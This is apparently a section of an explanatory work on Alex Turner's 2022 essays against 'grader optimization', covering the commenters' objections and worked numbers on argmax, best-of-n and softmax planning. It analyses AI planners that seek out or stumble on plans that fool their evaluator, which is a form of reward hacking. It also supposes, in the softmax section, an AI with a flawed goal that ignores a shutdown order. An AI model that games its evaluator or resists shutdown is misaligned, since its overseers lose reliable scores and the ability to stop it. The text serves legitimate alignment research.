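Quantilizers, pessimism and the other rules for flawed evaluators restrain a planner that would otherwise take whatever scores highest. In a series of online essays in 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers should not build that kind of planner. Turner also argued that an agent that understood its own planning would avoid searching for its evaluator's errors. Other researchers disputed both claims in the comments.

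### Aiming at evaluations

Turner's example is an AI that should make as many diamonds as possible. One part of it proposes plans, and an evaluator, which Turner calls the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose training succeeds completely, and the first part's only goal is to find plans with high grades. It then has as much reason to look for a plan that the grader overrates as for one that would make many diamonds. Turner calls this grader optimization, where the agent's main or only goal is to raise the grader's output.

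Using an evaluator doesn't by itself make a planner a grader optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. The argument doesn't depend on tampering with the grader, because the grader can be a mathematical function that no agent could alter.

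A parable in the first essay contrasts a child who wants to work hard and behave well with one who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. They act alike at first, but then the second child notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher when they involve spending time near the teacher. Later he finds that a strange pattern of chalk marks, viewed with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would make his model of her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to look for such a pattern, since drawing it isn't hard work.

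Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the planner. A simpler goal, such as planting flowers, would not help, because the planner would still look for ways to fool the grader judging the flowers. A later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, describes robust grading as both extremely hard and unnecessary.

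### Caring about diamonds or about scores

Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions. A person who values sweets might reach for them when they are in sight and plan to get some when hungry. The person would still value sweets without one of these influences, so the collection does not have to be perfect. Turner also argues that a value isn't a score to maximize.

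An agent that compares plans still needs some way to rank them. In Turner's sketch of a diamond-valuing agent, the program starts with an empty plan and samples five possible changes. It accepts the first change that its world model predicts will lead to more diamonds, then repeats. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why this was not grader optimization, since the loop seemed to exist only to raise the predicted number of diamonds.

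Turner replied that making local improvements is very different from finding the global maximum. Turner added that the two kinds of agent would propose different plans, because training an agent to produce diamonds would teach it to think of ways to make diamonds, while training it to produce high grades would teach it to think of ways to study the grader. Turner admitted to still being somewhat confused about exactly where the distinction lay, and none of the definitions offered in the exchange settled it.

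Two versions of the program illustrate the disagreement. One scores a plan by how many diamonds its world model predicts, and the other by the number its world model predicts the grader will output. If a plan would cause a numerical error that makes the grader return infinity, the first version rejects it because it predicts no diamonds, while the second accepts it. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a chemical process will yield a million diamonds, both versions accept a plan to use that process. Scoring plans by predicted diamonds therefore protects an agent from tricks it can foresee, but not from errors it doesn't know about.

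A planner can exploit an evaluator without any motive to do so, and many of the failures in earlier sections are of this kind. On the Wall task, for example, the cross-entropy method replaced working plans with failing ones because the failing ones had lower predicted costs. Turner accepts that an agent with good values can also choose a plan it has overrated, and claims only that it would not seek out such plans.

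One commenter distinguished between grading plans and aiming for high grades. An algorithm may list several plans and grade them, which the commenter thought was true of people almost by definition. That doesn't imply that the agent's goal is to get high grades, which would make it like a hedonist who aims at good feelings instead of at things in the world. Turner replied that the comment contained nothing to disagree with.

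### Evaluating the method as well as the plan

A planner that runs an argmax predicts the outcome of carrying out each plan. Another commenter pointed out that it could also predict the outcome of using a particular method to generate plans. Such an agent would predict that scoring every possible plan and taking the best would turn up a plan that exploits the evaluator's errors, so it would reject that method. In Vivek Hebbar's slightly different version, an agent that treats its evaluator as a rough guide to what it values can use the same evaluator to judge the plan "search widely and take the top score", and the evaluator may give that plan a low score.

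In the running example, where 1 plan in 1,000 scores 10 but is worth −10, an agent that knows how common and how bad the fooling plans are can calculate that best-of-34 has an average true value of about 1.7, while argmax over a million plans gets −10. It would choose best-of-34. But an agent that has checked only 100 random plans has probably seen no errors. If it concludes that its scores are correct, it will expect argmax to find a plan worth about 4.9, and choose argmax.

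Reflection therefore replaces the problem of evaluating plans with that of evaluating search methods, which can be much easier. An agent choosing among ten search methods has far fewer chances to be misled than one choosing among a million plans. This advantage shrinks if the agent can invent methods as freely as it invents plans.

General knowledge about evaluators may also help an agent avoid exploiting its own. An agent that understands the optimizer's curse could distrust a score of 10 if no score it had checked was above 3. But it would have no such warning if the plans that fooled the evaluator scored 3.

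Turner's argument that argmax is wasteful rests on a similar idea. An agent that searches every possible input to its evaluator must also spend effort defending the evaluator against the worst of them, so it works against itself. Shah objected that this conflict exists only if the agent cares about something other than the evaluator's score. An agent that wants only high scores makes no mistake by its own standards when it fools the evaluator. A commenter who had defended Turner's argument conceded that it was overstated on this point. The process is still wasteful by the designers' standards, but such an agent has no reason to change its method.

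### Searching less

The first reply to Turner's opening essay was that planning may be too useful to give up. The reply argued that if planning makes AI systems more capable, people will build systems that plan, or systems will learn to plan during training, and someone will have to make that planning safe. Turner answered that the criticism applied only to designs that make high evaluations the goal or that search every possible plan, not to planning itself.

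Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether an agent that closes off dangerous parts of the search is still running an argmax over what remains. Turner thought this description was misleading, because people seldom consider more than about three plans at a time and most of the work is deciding what to think about. As in best-of-n sampling, choosing among three plans can make a plan that fools the evaluator at most three times as common among the agent's choices as among its proposals. In the running example, the agent would choose such a plan only 0.3% of the time.

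How much that limit helps depends on the proposals. Shah pointed out that considering only two or three plans provides no safety by itself, because a capable agent's proposals are not random. They might be safe if they closely resembled plans that had worked before, but an agent limited to such plans could not do anything very new. Years of training may also have shaped the proposals to score well. In that case, a planner that chooses among only three proposals can still exploit its evaluator heavily, because most of the selection happened during training.

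Another suggestion comes from a participant in *I don't think the GPS "searches over all relevant plans"*, a discussion of general-purpose search. The participant describes a search that penalizes its own thinking, so it looks for an efficient solution rather than the best plan. This would limit the number of candidates, but the limit depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent in the running example believes that all its scores are correct. If the penalty for considering each plan is 0.03, the agent should stop at about 16 candidates, and it picks a fooling plan 1.6% of the time. If the penalty falls to 0.0003, it should consider nearly 1,000 candidates, and it picks a fooling plan about 62% of the time. Faster hardware would lower the penalty and so remove the protection, even if the agent's goals stayed the same.

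### Whether people avoid the problem

Turner offered people as evidence that intelligent agents can pursue goals without exploiting errors in their own judgment. Dai drew the opposite lesson, because people join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies after considering quite few ideas. Turner suggested that other people usually design such ideas to win converts, but Dai thought that many came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as that society does, and so might find as many bad ones.

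The risk depends heavily on how many plans are considered. Suppose one plan in a million is persuasive but disastrous. A person who considers three plans a day for 50 years has about a 5% chance of encountering one. A thousand such people would encounter about 55 between them. Habits of thought that look safe in one person could therefore be unsafe in a large group of AI agents, particularly if the agents copy each other's ideas.

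Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than the essays had assumed, but thought the main point still held because an agent with good values would try to avoid them. The commenter tailcalled gave an example of how trying could fail. The hard-working child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the child could make this mistake. The child focuses on the plan that fools him because it seems to offer so much of what he values. Good intentions reduce deliberate exploitation, but they don't stop an agent from overrating a plan.

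### Uncertainty and softmax

One commenter argued that the debate about argmax was misplaced because no useful AI would plan that way. Uncertainty about the future grows exponentially with time, so an argmax over distant outcomes would mostly select noise. The commenter thought that handling this uncertainty correctly leads to something more like softmax, the score-weighted random choice used in soft best-of-n. Dai replied that the safety arguments apply equally well to softmax. If an AI with a flawed goal expects to achieve vastly more by ignoring a shutdown order, it will ignore the order almost every time under softmax.

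Dai is right when the gap between scores is large compared with the temperature. Between two options, softmax picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if the gap equals the temperature, and 99.995% of the time if the gap is ten times the temperature. In the shutdown case, however, the problem is a wrong goal rather than a misjudged plan, and the AI may predict the consequences of disobeying quite accurately.

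Softmax also selects noise, so the claim about noise is weaker than it sounds. Suppose there are a million options whose true values and errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The option that softmax picks at temperature 1 has an average true value and an average error of about 1 each. For argmax, both averages are about 3.4. Argmax therefore finds a better plan on average, and error makes up half of the average score in both cases. When the problem is a few large errors, softmax can be little better than argmax, as exponential tilting at temperature 1 was in the running example.

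Other commenters debated whether sampling plausible plans, conditioned on their success, is a form of argmax. They concluded that, like planning as inference, it maximizes over distributions of plans rather than over single plans.

### Putting the values in

Shah's main objection was that Turner compared a flawed evaluator to an agent whose values were already right. Developers would have to instil those values, and their judgments during training can also be wrong. If they mistakenly reward an agent meant to value diamonds for showing them a picture of diamonds, it may come to value the pictures. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz. Similarly, a mother who tries to raise a hard-working child might get one who loves difficulty for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while their grades fall.

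Turner replied that values can be somewhat wrong and still lead to good results. A person who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white diamonds would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an agent that cares only about evaluations would not. This argument seems right for small differences between values, but Shah's examples are agents that pursue the wrong thing altogether. Shah also saw an advantage in aiming at evaluations, because designers can leave some questions open and let the evaluator's judgment improve later.

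The evidence on training favours Shah's side of this exchange. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the proxy score while the gold score fell, whether or not the trained model had any concept of a grader. Training selects among possible agents much as a planner selects among plans, so a flaw in the developers' judgment can shape the agent before it makes any plans of its own. Turner's design still needs a good evaluator, but one that is reliable on the behaviour that occurs in training, which is a much smaller set than all possible plans.

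### Whether rivals would win

Dai also raised the practical worry that an AI designed to avoid argmax might lose to a competitor's AI that uses it. Turner thought this was backwards, since argmax wastes computation and finds bad plans.

Which of them is right depends on the evaluator. If every score in the running example were correct, argmax over a million plans would get 4.9 and best-of-34 only about 2.1. With the fooling plans included, best-of-34 does better. Exact search would also have lost to beam search in machine translation, but searching harder is an advantage where a reliable check can replace the learned score. A competitor could also gain from fooling plans for a while if the harm came late or fell on other people.

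### Telling motive from selection

Experiments with best-of-n or the cross-entropy method can't settle whether a capable planner would be motivated to exploit its evaluator, because those planners search by a fixed rule. A better test would train two agents on the same tasks, one rewarded for real outcomes and the other for an evaluator's scores. The evaluator would have a known flaw that the base model triggers once in 10,000 attempts. Choosing among 16 of the base model's proposals can raise that rate to at most 0.16%. If 5% of an agent's proposals triggered the flaw before any selection, the agent would have learned to produce plans that exploit it.

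The experimenters could then tell both agents about the flaw and let them decide how many plans to consider. If Turner is right, the agent trained on outcomes should avoid the overrated plans, search less or ask for an independent check, while the agent trained on scores should exploit the flaw more often. If both agents exploited the flaw more often, training on outcomes would have failed to instil the intended value, as Shah feared. If both avoided it, rewarding an agent for its scores would not have been enough to make that agent a grader optimizer.
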